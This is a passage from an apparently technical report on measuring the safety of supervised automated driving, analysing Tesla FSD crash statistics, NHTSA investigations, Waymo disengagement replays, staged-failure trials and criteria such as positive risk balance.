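Neither objection affects the comparison with manually driven Teslas, which have the same sensors and whose crashes are counted under the same definition. The threefold difference in that comparison is the stronger evidence for FSD, but it also has weaknesses. Tesla acknowledges some of them in *Article 39*, its evidence for European approval. The company separates its data by road type but can't control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. It describes the results as observational associations, not causal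 estimates.

Differences in driving conditions alone could make FSD look much safer than manual driving. As an invented example, suppose Teslas have a major collision every 5 million miles in easy conditions and every million miles in difficult ones, whether or not FSD is on. If drivers do 90% of their FSD miles in easy conditions but only half of their manual miles, FSD will appear more than twice as safe even though it prevents no crashes. Separating the data by road type removes some of this effect, but not the part caused by drivers switching FSD off when it starts to snow.

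The timing of a takeover can determine whether a crash is counted as FSD or manual. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was active in the five seconds before impact. NHTSA's order uses 30 seconds. If FSD makes an error and the driver takes over but crashes eight seconds later, Tesla counts it as a manual crash.

Still, this rule seems unlikely to explain the whole difference. At the manual rate, cars using FSD would have had about 4,700 major collisions instead of 1,579. To explain that gap, there would have to be around two late-takeover crashes for every crash Tesla attributed to FSD. The senators also warn that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that reports it, but this could happen in either mode.

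The mix of driving also changes over time. Motorhead points out that the share of FSD miles driven off highways rose from 36% in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42% in its October 2026 report. The overall crash rate could therefore rise even if neither the software nor its drivers got worse.

Tesla credits the low collision rates partly to drivers taking over when necessary. It offers some evidence that they pay attention, reporting that the car's monitoring system had warned the driver in the seven seconds before only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes. But a driver who avoids a warning may not be watching the road, and Mueller and colleagues found that drivers learned to satisfy an earlier version of Tesla's monitoring.

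Tesla's engineering fleet also drove more than 793,000 miles with FSD in eight European countries, and the company reports no collisions caused by the system's performance. If the count is complete, the rate of such collisions was probably below one per 264,000 miles. This is encouraging for trained drivers and the system together, but the count doesn't include collisions the drivers prevented.

More independent evidence comes from insurance and crash records. In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and its affiliate, the Highway Loss Data Institute, studied Nissan and BMW vehicles and found no convincing evidence that partial automation reduced crashes or insurance claims beyond what features such as automatic emergency braking already achieved.

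These studies have a different weakness from Tesla's. Researchers can usually tell whether a car has partial automation, but not whether the driver had switched it on. If drivers use a feature for 10% of their miles and it halves their crash rate on those miles, total crashes fall by only about 5%, which is hard to detect. The vehicles also had older and simpler systems than FSD. The results give no reason to think that adding a supervised system generally makes driving much safer, but they don't rule out a benefit from a particular system.

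### Investigations of Autopilot and Full Self-Driving

NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's older driver assistance system, shows more clearly how customers fail as supervisors. By the time the agency closed the investigation in April 2024, it had identified 211 crashes in which the front of a Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle even though an attentive driver would have had time to respond. In 59 of the crashes it examined, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those for ten seconds or more. Most drivers braked or steered too late, or not at all.

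Five seconds is much longer than the 1.75 seconds available in the earlier example of a silent failure. These drivers probably weren't looking, or were looking but expected the car to respond. But the sample contains only crashes, so it doesn't show how many other drivers saw a similar hazard and braked.

Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen Autopilot's attention checks. NHTSA opened another investigation in 2024 to determine whether the changes were adequate.

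NHTSA is examining how FSD performs in sun glare, fog and airborne dust. It opened the investigation in 2024 after four crashes. By spring 2026, it had expanded the investigation to nine crashes and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*. An upgrade means that the agency has found signs of a safety problem, though it may still close the case without finding a defect. The investigation covers 3.2 million vehicles and could lead to a recall if the agency finds a defect.

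NHTSA found that Tesla's FSD failed to detect the poor visibility and didn't alert the driver until just before impact. In several crashes, FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla says a software update would have affected about a third of the crashes, but NHTSA isn't convinced that updates have fixed the problem. Glare and fog can also impair the driver's view, so the same conditions can cause both the system and the driver to miss a hazard.

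A separate investigation, opened in late 2025, covers 58 incidents in which Teslas reportedly broke traffic laws while using self-driving technology. ABC News' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026) reports that the incidents led to more than a dozen crashes and fires and nearly two dozen injuries.

In June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 crossed a lawn at high speed in Katy, Texas, hit a house and killed Martha Avila, 76, who was inside. ABC News reported that the driver told the sheriff's office he had been using the automated driving feature. NHTSA opened a special investigation. *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) reports a finding in July that apparently concerns this case.

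An override can turn a safe situation into a fatal one, for instance if the driver presses the wrong pedal. It can also be a failed attempt to correct the car's error. If FSD would have kept the car on the road in Katy, the driver's intervention caused the crash, which then belongs in the risk model's harmful-intervention term rather than in λ × q. The override alone doesn't establish that FSD would have kept the car on the road.

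Crash statistics don't show whether the car or the driver was in control at impact. Tesla's five-second rule attributes a crash to FSD even if the driver had already taken over. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described three more such deadly crashes from federal filings. NHTSA's order covers systems that were active up to 30 seconds before a crash, so "engaged" doesn't necessarily mean the system was still driving at impact.

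### Why the crash rate doesn't reveal q

Tesla's automation made seven contacts in its first 800,000 or so robotaxi miles. This contact rate is the product of the hazard rate and the probability that the monitors miss a hazard, so many different pairs of values could produce it.

| Share of hazards the monitors missed | Hazards in 800,000 miles | Miles per hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 14 | 57,000 |
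| 1 in 10 | 70 | 11,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 700 | 1,100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7,000 | 110 |

In the top row, the software is fairly good and the monitors catch few of its mistakes. In the bottom row, the software makes a dangerous mistake every four or five hours at an average of 25 mph, and the monitors catch almost all of them. Both rows fit the same crash record. More miles wouldn't show which is right, because they would only give a more precise estimate of the software's error rate multiplied by the share of errors the monitors miss.

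The crash rate is the same in every row, so the difference may not matter to a passenger in a monitored car, but it matters a great deal to a company that wants to remove the monitors. Removing the monitors would double the number of contacts if they had missed half of the hazards, and multiply it by 1,000 if they had missed one in 1,000. The difference also matters to a company that wants to hire less experienced monitors or apply one fleet's hazard reduction factor to another.

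FSD's figure of 6 million miles per major collision likewise combines the software's contribution with the driver's. To separate the two, a developer has to count the hazards that supervisors caught as well as those they missed, for example by using simulations like Waymo's.

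## How can one measure whether monitoring prevents accidents?

Crash reports don't show how many hazards arose or how many the supervisor missed, so a developer who wants to estimate q has to collect both numbers.

### From a claim to an upper limit on q

A company could test the claim that its trained safety drivers, in the first four hours of a shift, prevent at least 98% of the collisions that its current software would otherwise cause on Phoenix streets with speed limits up to 45 mph. This claim specifies the hazards, the people and the conditions, and it implies a q of 0.02 or less, whereas "our safety drivers are reliable" is too vague to test. The company would need new evidence if it rewrote the software or started driving at 65 mph.

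The company then has to count the hazards. If the supervisor catches a hazard, the log usually shows a disengagement. A missed hazard may end in a crash, but if another driver swerves out of the way, the log will show neither a disengagement nor a crash. To find these cases, the company has to search its recordings for times when other people braked or steered hard around its cars. If it leaves them out, its estimate of q will be too low.

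It also needs a rule, fixed in advance, for deciding whether the supervisor resolved a hazard. A driver who brakes late and hits a van at 5 mph instead of 30 has made the crash less severe but has still missed the hazard, because q concerns whether a crash happens. The number of misses divided by the number of hazards estimates q, and the sample size determines how much higher the true value could plausibly be.

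Researchers can measure how often a supervisor prevents accidents by staging failures, by simulating what would have happened without the supervisor, or by comparing driving with and without one. Where no such data exist, an analyst can estimate the likelihood of human error from the nature of the task.

### Staged failures

Researchers who stage a failure know exactly how many hazards each person faced. Suppose n people face one hazard each and nobody misses. If the true miss probability is q, the chance of such a perfect record is (1 − q)ⁿ. The usual convention is to rule out any q that would produce it less than 5% of the time, so a trial supports a given limit on q when

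(1 − q)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

| Successes in a row | Highest plausible q (95% confidence) | Hazard reduction factor supported |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.14 | 7 |
| 29 | 0.10 | 10 |
| 299 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 2,995 | 0.001 | 1,000 |

For large trials, the limit is roughly 3 divided by n.

The car industry customarily tests controllability with 20 drivers. This trial comes from a voluntary code of practice for driver assistance systems, written by RESPONSE, a project funded by the European Commission. Weitzel (2013) explains in *Objective Controllability Assessment for Unintended ADAS Reactions* that the code accepts 20 successes out of 20 as sufficient for controllability class C2. But that result supports only about 85% controllability, and C2 starts at 90%, which would take 29 drivers to show. Class C1 would take 299, which the code considers too much effort, so experts commonly use their judgement to separate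 C1 from C2.

Large trials are also risky for the developer, because a good system can fail them. Weitzel points out that if 99% of drivers can handle a malfunction, the system has only a 75% chance of passing a trial that requires 29 successes in a row. If the true q is 0.005, half the limit that a 299-person trial is meant to support, the system has a 22% chance of passing that trial. If one person fails to handle the malfunction, the developer needs 473 people in total to support the same limit.

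A developer might repeat a small trial until it passes. If only 90% of drivers can handle a malfunction, all 20 drivers in a trial will succeed about 12% of the time, so five trials give a nearly even chance of at least one perfect result. That result is weak evidence unless the developer also reports the other trials.

The rule assumes that each result is independent, so the number of people tested matters. Ten drivers who each face 30 hazards produce 300 results, but one careless driver may account for many of the misses. A standard correction divides the number of results by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of hazards per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's results. With ρ at 0.1, the 300 results carry about as much information as 77 independent ones. A perfect record then supports a q of about 0.04 rather than 0.01.

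### What a perfect result leaves out

*Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*, by Witt, Raisch and colleagues, describes failures that BMW researchers staged on a highway in Phoenix. Twenty people drove at about 65 to 70 mph with their hands off the wheel while a trained safety driver sat in the passenger seat with a set of pedals and hidden functions on a switch panel. The safety driver could make the car drift towards the shoulder. Each participant experienced one drift with an urgent warning and, later, one without.

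The researchers had usable video of 18 participants. All of them steered back after both drifts, 0.4 to 1.4 seconds after the car began to move sideways, and they reacted faster when warned. Eighteen successes on the silent drift support a q of no more than 0.15.

Even that limit applies only to attentive drivers. The safety driver triggered a drift only when the participant was watching the road, traffic was light and the shoulder was clear. This was a sensible precaution, and it let the researchers study steering ability separately from distraction. But a customer's q depends on both:

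q = (share of hazards met while attentive × q when attentive) + (share met while inattentive × q when inattentive)

Suppose a driver misses 1% of hazards when attentive and 50% when inattentive, and is inattentive during a fifth of all hazards. The driver then misses 10.8% of hazards overall (q = 0.108), almost 11 times the rate one would expect in a trial with only attentive drivers.

The result also depends on how success is defined. Some of BMW's participants reacted so strongly that the safety driver helped to steady the car, and several put a wheel over the lane marking. The researchers counted these drifts as controlled because nobody swerved or came close to crashing and there was room on the shoulder. Some might have been crashes if there had been a barrier beside the lane.

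Weitzel suggests judging such trials by the point of no return, the last moment when braking or steering as hard as the car allows would prevent the collision. A participant who reacts later counts as having failed to prevent the collision, even if the obstacle is made of foam or isn't there at all. If the participant reacts earlier, the researcher still has to check whether the response was strong enough.

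### People who know they are being tested

Participants in a staged trial may watch the road more carefully because they know they are in a study. BMW's drivers had cameras pointed at their faces and hands, and a stranger sat beside them with a set of pedals. If they were more alert than usual, their miss rate was lower than it would be on an ordinary commute.

Drivers are also much less surprised by a failure when they have already experienced one. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers were about a second faster on their second takeover than on their first. In the BMW trial the silent drift always came second, so participants already knew that the car could leave its lane. They still responded more slowly to it than to the warned drift, and the gap might have been wider if the silent drift had come first.

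Researchers can reduce these effects by exposing each participant to only one failure, after a long uneventful drive, and by not revealing what the study is about. They can't eliminate the effects, because people have to consent to taking part.

An employer can also stage safe failures during ordinary shifts, with a second person ready to take control, and tell its safety drivers that tests happen but not when. The drivers may well become more vigilant as a result, but this improves their everyday monitoring as well as their test results, as long as the company keeps running the tests. If it stops, the q it measured may no longer apply.

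### Replaying disengagements

Safety drivers also prevent crashes during ordinary driving, outside staged tests. Developers can count these prevented crashes by counterfactual simulation, which Google and Waymo used to identify simulated contacts. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* covers 6.1 million miles around Phoenix in 2019 with a trained operator behind the wheel, and 65,000 driverless miles up to September 2020.

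After a takeover, the car follows the operator's path, so the recording doesn't show what the software would have done. Waymo's engineers give the recorded sensor data to the same version of the software and simulate the next few seconds, starting from the car's position and speed at the takeover. They check whether the simulated car ever overlaps the recorded position of another road user.

The simulation can show an overlap even when the vehicles would not have collided. For example, the car might slow for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross, and the operator takes over and drives on. In the simulation the car keeps slowing, and the vehicle behind drives through it because it follows its recorded path, on which it never needed to brake. A real driver would probably have slowed down. In such cases the engineers replace the recorded path with a model of how people avoid collisions, which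 reacts after a delay and then brakes or steers within human limits. If the vehicles still touch, the engineers count a simulated contact.

Fewer than 0.1% of disengagements, 27 in all, led to simulated contact. The cars also had 20 actual contacts, 19 in supervised driving and one in driverless operation. Naively dividing the 27 contacts that operators averted by the 46 actual and averted contacts in supervised driving suggests that operators prevented 59% of crashes, for a q of 0.41.

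The types of contact show why that figure is misleading.

| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Crossing or turning traffic | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist striking the car | 1 | 2 |
| Reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

(The totals differ from 20 and 27 because Waymo lists two actual contacts by their simulated outcomes. In both, the operator had taken over, and the simulated impact without the takeover was worse.)

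In all 14 actual rear-end contacts, someone else ran into the back of the Waymo, which had already stopped in eight of them. An operator waiting at a red light can do little to prevent the driver behind from hitting the car. Excluding the rear-end contacts, operators prevented between 81% and 87% of the rest, depending on how the two reclassified events are counted. The implied q falls from 0.41 to between 0.13 and 0.19, although the operators' performance hasn't changed.

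The lower range is also imperfect, because it omits hazards that an operator missed and another road user resolved. The method can't find these hazards because they produce neither a disengagement nor a contact. Including them would raise q.

The count of averted contacts also depends on the simulator being extremely accurate. If the 27 averted contacts are less than 0.1% of all disengagements, there were more than 27,000 disengagements. If the simulator wrongly classified one in 1,000 of those as not leading to contact, it missed about as many averted contacts as it found.

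In some cases the outcome depends on a guess about how another person would have acted. The simulated head-on collision involved a car coming the wrong way late at night. Waymo's software would have stopped the car in its lane, and the engineers assumed that the other driver, probably impaired or very tired, would have kept going and hit it at 29 mph. If they had assumed that the driver would swerve, the simulation might have shown no collision, and the operator would not have been credited with preventing one.

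Waymo's model produces one response to each situation. According to the study, engineers could instead simulate a range of responses, though this is more complex. If three of ten equally plausible responses led to contact, they could count 0.3 of an averted contact.

*Driving Behavior and Safety Targets* (Olleja, 2026) compared the reference driver models in UN Regulation 157 with real drivers in dangerous situations and found that the models did not behave like the competent and careful drivers they are supposed to represent. It also found that crashes simulated from non-crash driving data could be much less severe than real ones, leading to inaccurate estimates of a safety system's benefit. Neither finding concerns Waymo's model, which the company calibrated with human collisions and near-collisions. But a developer should check its simulator against events with known outcomes before using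 it to credit a supervisor with preventing accidents.

Waymo used the software version running at the time of each takeover, because it had already used those disengagements to improve newer versions. The result therefore describes the hazards of 2019. Despite these problems, replay is probably the best way to count the hazards that supervisors catch in everyday driving, because it uses real errors by the automation and responses from people who weren't in an experiment.

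### Driving with and without a supervisor

Dividing the supervised crash rate by the unsupervised one gave an impossible q for Tesla's robotaxis, but Waymo's records allow another rough estimate. Victor, Kusano and colleagues examined one million miles that Waymo's cars drove in parts of California and Arizona with nobody behind the wheel. The cars were involved in 20 contacts, of which nine caused no damage and none led to a reported injury.

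That is one contact every 50,000 miles, compared with one every 321,000 in the supervised driving of 2019. The ratio gives a q of 0.16. Because the ratio includes rear-end contacts, it means little that this q falls within the replay study's range that excludes them.

The replay study offers a better check. It counted 46 actual and averted contacts, which implies that unsupervised cars would have had one contact every 133,000 miles. The driverless cars actually had contacts more than two and a half times as often. Waymo's simulator may have missed some hazards, or the streets in California may have been harder to drive on than those around Phoenix. Without data from the same streets, nobody can tell how much each contributed.

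The software and the traffic also changed between the two studies. In other comparisons, the bias could be in the opposite direction if a company first removes supervisors where its cars do best, as Tesla may have done.

A company could avoid most of these problems by randomly assigning supervisors to some of the cars running the same software on the same routes. It would do so only once it believed the unsupervised cars were safe, and by then there might be few crashes to compare. Waymo's driverless record has since grown to more than 220 million miles, according to Quartz (2026). But the published comparison is with human drivers, so it doesn't show how well Waymo's operators supervised.

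### Human reliability analysis

When engineers in other industries have too few observations of a task to measure its error rate, they can use human reliability analysis to estimate the rate from a description of the task. The analyst breaks the task into steps, gives each a basic probability of error, and adjusts it for conditions such as fatigue, training or time pressure. Bridges and colleagues use a formula of this kind for plant operators.

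When applied to a supervisor, this method is most useful for extending a measurement to conditions that the trial did not cover. If a daytime trial gives a q of 0.02 and slight fatigue typically doubles errors, the analyst can provisionally use 0.04 for the end of a night shift. The doubling figure comes from industrial plants, so someone still has to check whether it applies to a person watching a car drive.

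An analyst can also combine such an estimate with observations. One simple way is to treat the estimate as if it came from a number of imaginary past hazards. Suppose the analyst expects a q of 0.02 and treats this as one miss in 50 hazards. After 100 real hazards without a miss, the combined estimate is one in 150, or about 0.007. A more pessimistic colleague who started from five misses in 50 would now have 0.033. Their estimates still differ by a factor of five, so with this little data the result depends heavily on the starting estimate.

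Researchers can also check a causal model against observed takeovers, as with the Bayesian network UC Davis describes. They can then revise the parts that don't match instead of accepting error rates from another industry.

Task analysis can also help a company choose what to measure. *Deriving human-system safety metrics for heavy-duty automated vehicle applications* (Cosmin-Spanoche, Correa-Jullian and colleagues, 2024) uses concurrent task analysis to identify the most critical tasks of a safety driver in an automated truck. This method traces how an error in one task can contribute to errors in others. *Automated Vehicle Safety* (Correa Jullian, Cohen D'Agostino and colleagues, 2026) combines several ways of identifying hazards to derive metrics for both safety drivers and remote operators.

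### Designing tests around mistaken beliefs

Driving more miles is an inefficient way to test a safety driver if most of those miles are uneventful. *A System-based Safety Assurance Framework for Human-Vehicle Interactions*, from the University of Warwick, presents a method for finding situations in which the driver is likely to make a mistake. The method builds on System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in which analysts identify actions that are unsafe in a particular context and then work out why someone might take them. The researchers applied their method to a prototype Level 4 vehicle.

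In one example, the car approaches a roundabout too fast with the automation off, and the safety driver brakes too late. The driver might believe that the automation is on, that it will slow the car, or that the roundabout is still far away. The analyst then looks for a cause of the belief, such as a dashboard that is slow to show that the automation has switched off.

The test team recreates that cause by delaying the update to the display as the car nears the roundabout, then observes what the driver does. To pass, the driver must avoid forming the mistaken belief, for example by not relying on the display alone.

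This pass criterion can reveal a dangerous design even if the driver happens to brake in time. But a driver with the right belief could still react too slowly, so a test meant to estimate q also has to record whether the car would have crashed. The method doesn't measure how often the display lags on real roads. The company needs that figure from its fleet records to work out how much the problem adds to the crash rate.

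### Indirect measures

Companies find it easier to record disengagements, eye movements and training hours than missed hazards. These three proxies may be related to how often human monitors miss hazards, but they can change while that rate stays the same.

The number of disengagements depends on the software, the supervisor and company policy. It falls when the software makes fewer errors, but also when the supervisor stops noticing them. According to simulations, more than 99.9% of Waymo's disengagements did not prevent any contact, so the total could change a lot without any change in the number of crashes prevented.

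A gaze score shows where someone is looking but not what they expect the car to do. In the Volvo experiment by Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, drivers hit an obstacle they were looking at. Witt and colleagues found that some participants wrongly believed they weren't responsible for the driving or didn't have to monitor it all the time. Their behaviour on video didn't reveal these beliefs, and they all reacted quickly to the drifts. Looking away for long periods is good evidence that q is high, but watching the road is weaker evidence that q is low.

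Training hours measure the company's effort. Uber's operator in Tempe had at least three weeks of training, including practice with jaywalkers. The content of training may matter more than its length, because practising with errors the automation actually makes can help people recognise them later.

Cosmin-Spanoche (2024) writes that safety metrics usually focus on how the automated system performs. UC Davis MoSAIC's *Human-Centered Safety Metrics for Autonomous Trucks* proposes adding measures of how people interact with the system, such as how often takeovers succeed and how often alerts go unacknowledged. The takeover success rate is close to 1 − q for hazards that come with a warning, if "success" means avoiding a crash and not just touching the wheel, but it doesn't cover silent failures.

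Proxies are useful because a company can collect them every day, whereas staged trials happen only occasionally. A sudden rise in unacknowledged alerts is a good reason to investigate before a crash happens. To use a proxy as evidence about q, the company would have to show that drivers who score badly on it also miss more hazards in staged trials.

### Could the person have made a difference?

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person overseeing an AI system is effective only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. A developer can use these conditions to examine whether each missed hazard was the supervisor's fault or one that anyone would have missed.

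Causal power means being able to change the outcome. A driver has none if a pedestrian steps out too close for the car to stop and there is no room to swerve. Sterz and colleagues also warn about "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. A remote operator's brake command is also a pseudo-option if the data link has failed.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the danger and what to do about it. The safety driver in the Warwick example lacks it if the dashboard is wrong and there is no other sign that the automation is off.

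Self-control includes the ability to stay attentive. Sterz and colleagues describe someone overseeing a fleet of automated vehicles in a job so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. They consider this oversight ineffective even though the person has the means to intervene. Someone with fitting intentions wants to reduce the risk and is willing to make the effort. A supervisor who watches a film because nobody checks lacks such intentions, and one whose employer discourages stopping the vehicles may come to lack them too.

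Sorting misses in this way shows what the company could improve. Suppose its supervisors missed ten of 200 hazards, and in six of the ten there was no time to act. Better training or stricter checks could prevent at most the other four misses, which would reduce q from 0.05 to 0.03. The company would have to change the car to reduce q further.

Cases where a crash was avoided need the same scrutiny. If the emergency brake had already started to stop the car when the driver touched the pedal, and would have prevented the crash on its own, the crash should not be counted as prevented by the driver.

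The four conditions don't yield a probability, so a supervisor could meet all four on most days and still miss more hazards than the company's risk model assumes. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough in a given setting.

### A worked assessment

Suppose a company has driven 500,000 miles with its own safety drivers and wants to let customers supervise the same software on the same roads. It has no crash record for customers yet, so it has to combine the number of hazards from its fleet with the miss probability from staged trials. The figures in this example are invented.

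The safety drivers disengaged the automation 6,000 times. Replay shows that 50 of these disengagements prevented a collision, and that the drivers failed to prevent four other collisions. The company sorts these 54 hazards into three types, then recruits 420 customers and stages one hazard for each customer.

The company calculates a 99% upper limit for each hazard count and each miss probability. Each of the six limits has a 1% chance of being too low, so the chance that all six hold is at least 94%. The last column is the product of the two limits in each row.

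| Hazard type | Hazards in 500,000 miles | Upper limit on hazards | Missed in trials | Upper limit on q | Crashes at both limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped vehicle ahead | 40 | 57.3 | 0 of 300 | 0.015 | 0.87 |
| Crossing traffic | 10 | 20.1 | 4 of 100 | 0.112 | 2.25 |
| Sudden steering error | 4 | 11.6 | 0 of 20 | 0.206 | 2.39 |
| Total | 54 | | 4 of 420 | | 5.51 |

The upper limit is 5.51 crashes in 500,000 miles, or one every 91,000 miles. The observed miss rates alone would give 0.4 crashes, or one every 1.25 million miles. A company that published only the second figure would hide most of the uncertainty, because the data are compatible with both.

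Steering errors contribute the most to the limit because the company tested only 20 people on them, even though they are the rarest hazard and nobody missed one. If the company tested 200 people and still saw no misses, the limit would improve to one crash every 148,000 miles. Doubling the trial for stopped vehicles to 600 people, again with no misses, would improve it only to one every 99,000 miles.

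If the company had pooled all 420 trials regardless of hazard type, it would have calculated a limit of about one crash every 250,000 miles. That is too optimistic, because 71% of the trials used the hazard that customers handled best.

The limit of one crash every 91,000 miles also assumes that customers miss no more hazards in everyday driving than they did under observation in the trials. If they missed twice as many, the limit would worsen to one crash every 45,000 miles. The limit also excludes crashes that customers cause by intervening needlessly, and crashes from kinds of hazard that the fleet hasn't met yet. At 95% confidence, a kind of hazard that never appeared in 500,000 miles could still occur up to three times per 500,000 miles, and no customer has practised for it.

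## When is a supervised system acceptably safe?

A company or a regulator can't decide whether a supervised car belongs on public roads from an accurate crash rate alone. They also have to decide what to compare the rate with, and whether a good average is enough.

### Positive risk balance

The most common criterion is positive risk balance, the condition that a vehicle causes no more harm overall than comparable human driving. It comes from an ethics commission set up by Germany's transport ministry, which wrote in 2017 that licensing automated systems was unjustifiable unless they promised to reduce harm compared with human driving. According to Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, the German car industry in particular has since adopted it as its guide to acceptable safety. (Widen is a law professor.)

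The criterion doesn't specify a margin. A 2017 report by Kalra and Groves popularised the view that vehicles only 10% safer than human drivers should go into service, because more people would die while waiting for better ones. Liu and colleagues found in 2018 that people might tolerate vehicles four to five times as safe as a human driver, but that a broadly acceptable goal would be vehicles a hundred times as safe. The table applies these margins to the imaginary car with one hazard per 1,000 miles, assuming that human drivers crash once every 500,000 miles.

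| Required safety | Miles per crash | Highest acceptable q | Hazard reduction factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to human drivers | 500,000 | 0.002 | 500 |
| 10% fewer crashes | 556,000 | 0.0018 | 556 |
| 4 times as safe | 2 million | 0.0005 | 2,000 |
| 100 times as safe | 50 million | 0.00002 | 50,000 |

To support a factor of 2,000, a company would need about 6,000 staged hazards without a miss.

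### When the supervised car is worse than its driver

Supervision can make automation much safer and still leave it more dangerous than ordinary driving. In a hypothetical example, a new car has automatic emergency braking, which works in every mode, and a driver assistance feature.

| Who is driving | Miles per crash |
|---|---|
| New car's automation, with nobody supervising | 20,000 |
| New car's automation, with a supervisor who catches nine hazards in ten | 200,000 |
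| A person in an average car on the same roads | 160,000 |
| The same person driving the new car manually | 400,000 |

The supervisor prevents 90% of the crashes, and the supervised car crashes less often than the average car. But its owner could halve the crash rate by switching the automation off. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. The emergency braking makes the car safer, but the automation cancels part of that gain, and the loss doesn't show up when the car is compared with older cars.

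Goodall (2023) estimated that early adopters of an automation feature had an 11% higher crash rate with it on than with it off. Cars using the feature still reportedly did much better than the US fleet. Tesla's 2026 figures for Full Self-Driving suggest a lower crash rate with the system on, but they don't control for traffic or weather.

For a customer's car, the fair comparison is therefore with the same car driven manually. A test vehicle is harder to justify, because without the test there would often be no trip and no risk. The case for testing depends on benefits to future road users, and Koopman and Widen consider it ethically controversial to expose people to extra danger today for the sake of those benefits.

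### Criteria beyond the average

Koopman and Widen consider positive risk balance necessary but not sufficient. They also want developers to avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable people, prevent driving that would count as negligent in a human, follow industry safety standards, meet regulators' requirements and treat people fairly.

In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman describes an extreme hypothetical in which automated cars reduce annual US road deaths from about 40,000 to 10,000, but all the remaining victims are children in school-zone crosswalks, hit by speeding cars that have just run red lights. He expects the public to reject this result despite the drop in deaths.

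A supervised car could shift risk in a less dramatic way. If supervisors are good at catching hazards involving other cars but poor at catching those involving pedestrians, total crashes could fall while pedestrians became worse off. Pedestrians would also get nothing in return for the added risk, unlike the customer, who gets an easier drive.

Koopman and Widen point out that courts judge negligence by what a driver did in a particular case, so a good record doesn't excuse running a red light. They want to hold software to the same rule. They would also count crashes that are legally someone else's fault, because drivers may keep running into the back of a car that brakes for no visible reason.

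Standards matter because deaths are too rare to measure early on. Two relevant standards, ISO 26262 and UL 4600, treat overall risk differently, as Koopman and Widen explain in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). ISO 26262 has engineers reduce the risk from each hazard but doesn't explicitly require them to add up the total, whereas UL 4600, which covers safety cases for autonomous vehicles, highly recommends doing so. Suppose a supervised car has 100 kinds of hazard, each of which leads to one crash every 20 million miles. Each seems negligible, but together they cause a crash every 200,000 miles.

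Fairness is harder to assess. Of 74 incidents in which San Francisco's fire department reported interference by robotaxis, 11 happened in or near the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. Koopman and Widen find this concerning, but they note that the district has some of the city's highest demand for emergency services, so one would expect more incidents there even if the cars behaved the same everywhere.

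The main argument for judging safety by the average alone is that extra conditions can delay a technology that saves lives. If automated cars would prevent 10% of 40,000 annual deaths, each year's delay in full deployment would result in 4,000 more deaths. Koopman replies that his conditions are thresholds, so a company has to be good enough on each one, not perfect.

Checking many conditions also makes false alarms more likely. If a regulator compares crash rates for 20 groups of road users, and each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance that at least one group will appear worse off by luck. Koopman's condition sensibly refers to a "substantive" increase in risk, but someone still has to define in advance the groups and how large an increase counts as substantive. Much of Koopman and Widen's case also rests on predictions about what the public will accept, which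 they support mainly with hypothetical examples.

The argument that delaying deployment leads to avoidable deaths is weaker for supervised cars than for driverless ones. A supervised car already has a person in the seat who can drive, so if the automation offers no safety benefit over manual driving, a delay means less convenience and perhaps slower development, but no additional deaths in the meantime.

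### How many miles are enough?

The United States had about 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. RAND calculated that an automated fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 mph day and night would take about 12 and a half years to drive that far, and the calculation assumes that neither the software nor the driving conditions change in that time. The method is the same as for staged trials, with miles in place of hazards.

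A company can support claims about less serious harm much sooner. About 1.5 million miles without a crash would be enough to show a rate below one per 500,000 miles. But Koopman and Widen warn that nobody yet knows how well minor crashes predict deaths, and that one faulty software update could cause a cluster of severe crashes across a fleet.

Engineers also know something about a car before it goes on the road. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) use a cautious form of Bayesian inference to combine this knowledge with the mileage. An ordinary Bayesian analysis starts with a probability for every possible death rate, which few assessors could justify. Zhao and colleagues ask only how confident the assessor is that the car meets a stated engineering goal, then make the assumptions least favourable to the car about everything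 else.

For a record with no deaths, the resulting confidence is approximately

θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]

Here θ is the assessor's initial confidence that the car meets its goal, ε is the death rate per mile that the goal allows, p is the human death rate per mile, and n is the number of miles driven. The formula assumes that a car that meets the goal only just meets it, and that a car that misses the goal is barely worse than a human driver and therefore hard to detect.

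In one example, the goal is for the car to be 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car meets this goal needs 69 million miles without a death to become 95% confident that it is at least as safe as a human driver, while one who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million. An assessor who starts out 95% confident wouldn't need any road testing, so the initial confidence needs good evidence behind it.

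Zhao and colleagues suggest that some of this evidence could come from simple safety mechanisms, such as one that stops the car, because engineers can verify these more thoroughly than machine learning. Engineers can't verify a human supervisor in the same way. If the assessor is 90% confident only because a risk model assumes a q of 0.001, the final result depends on that assumption too.

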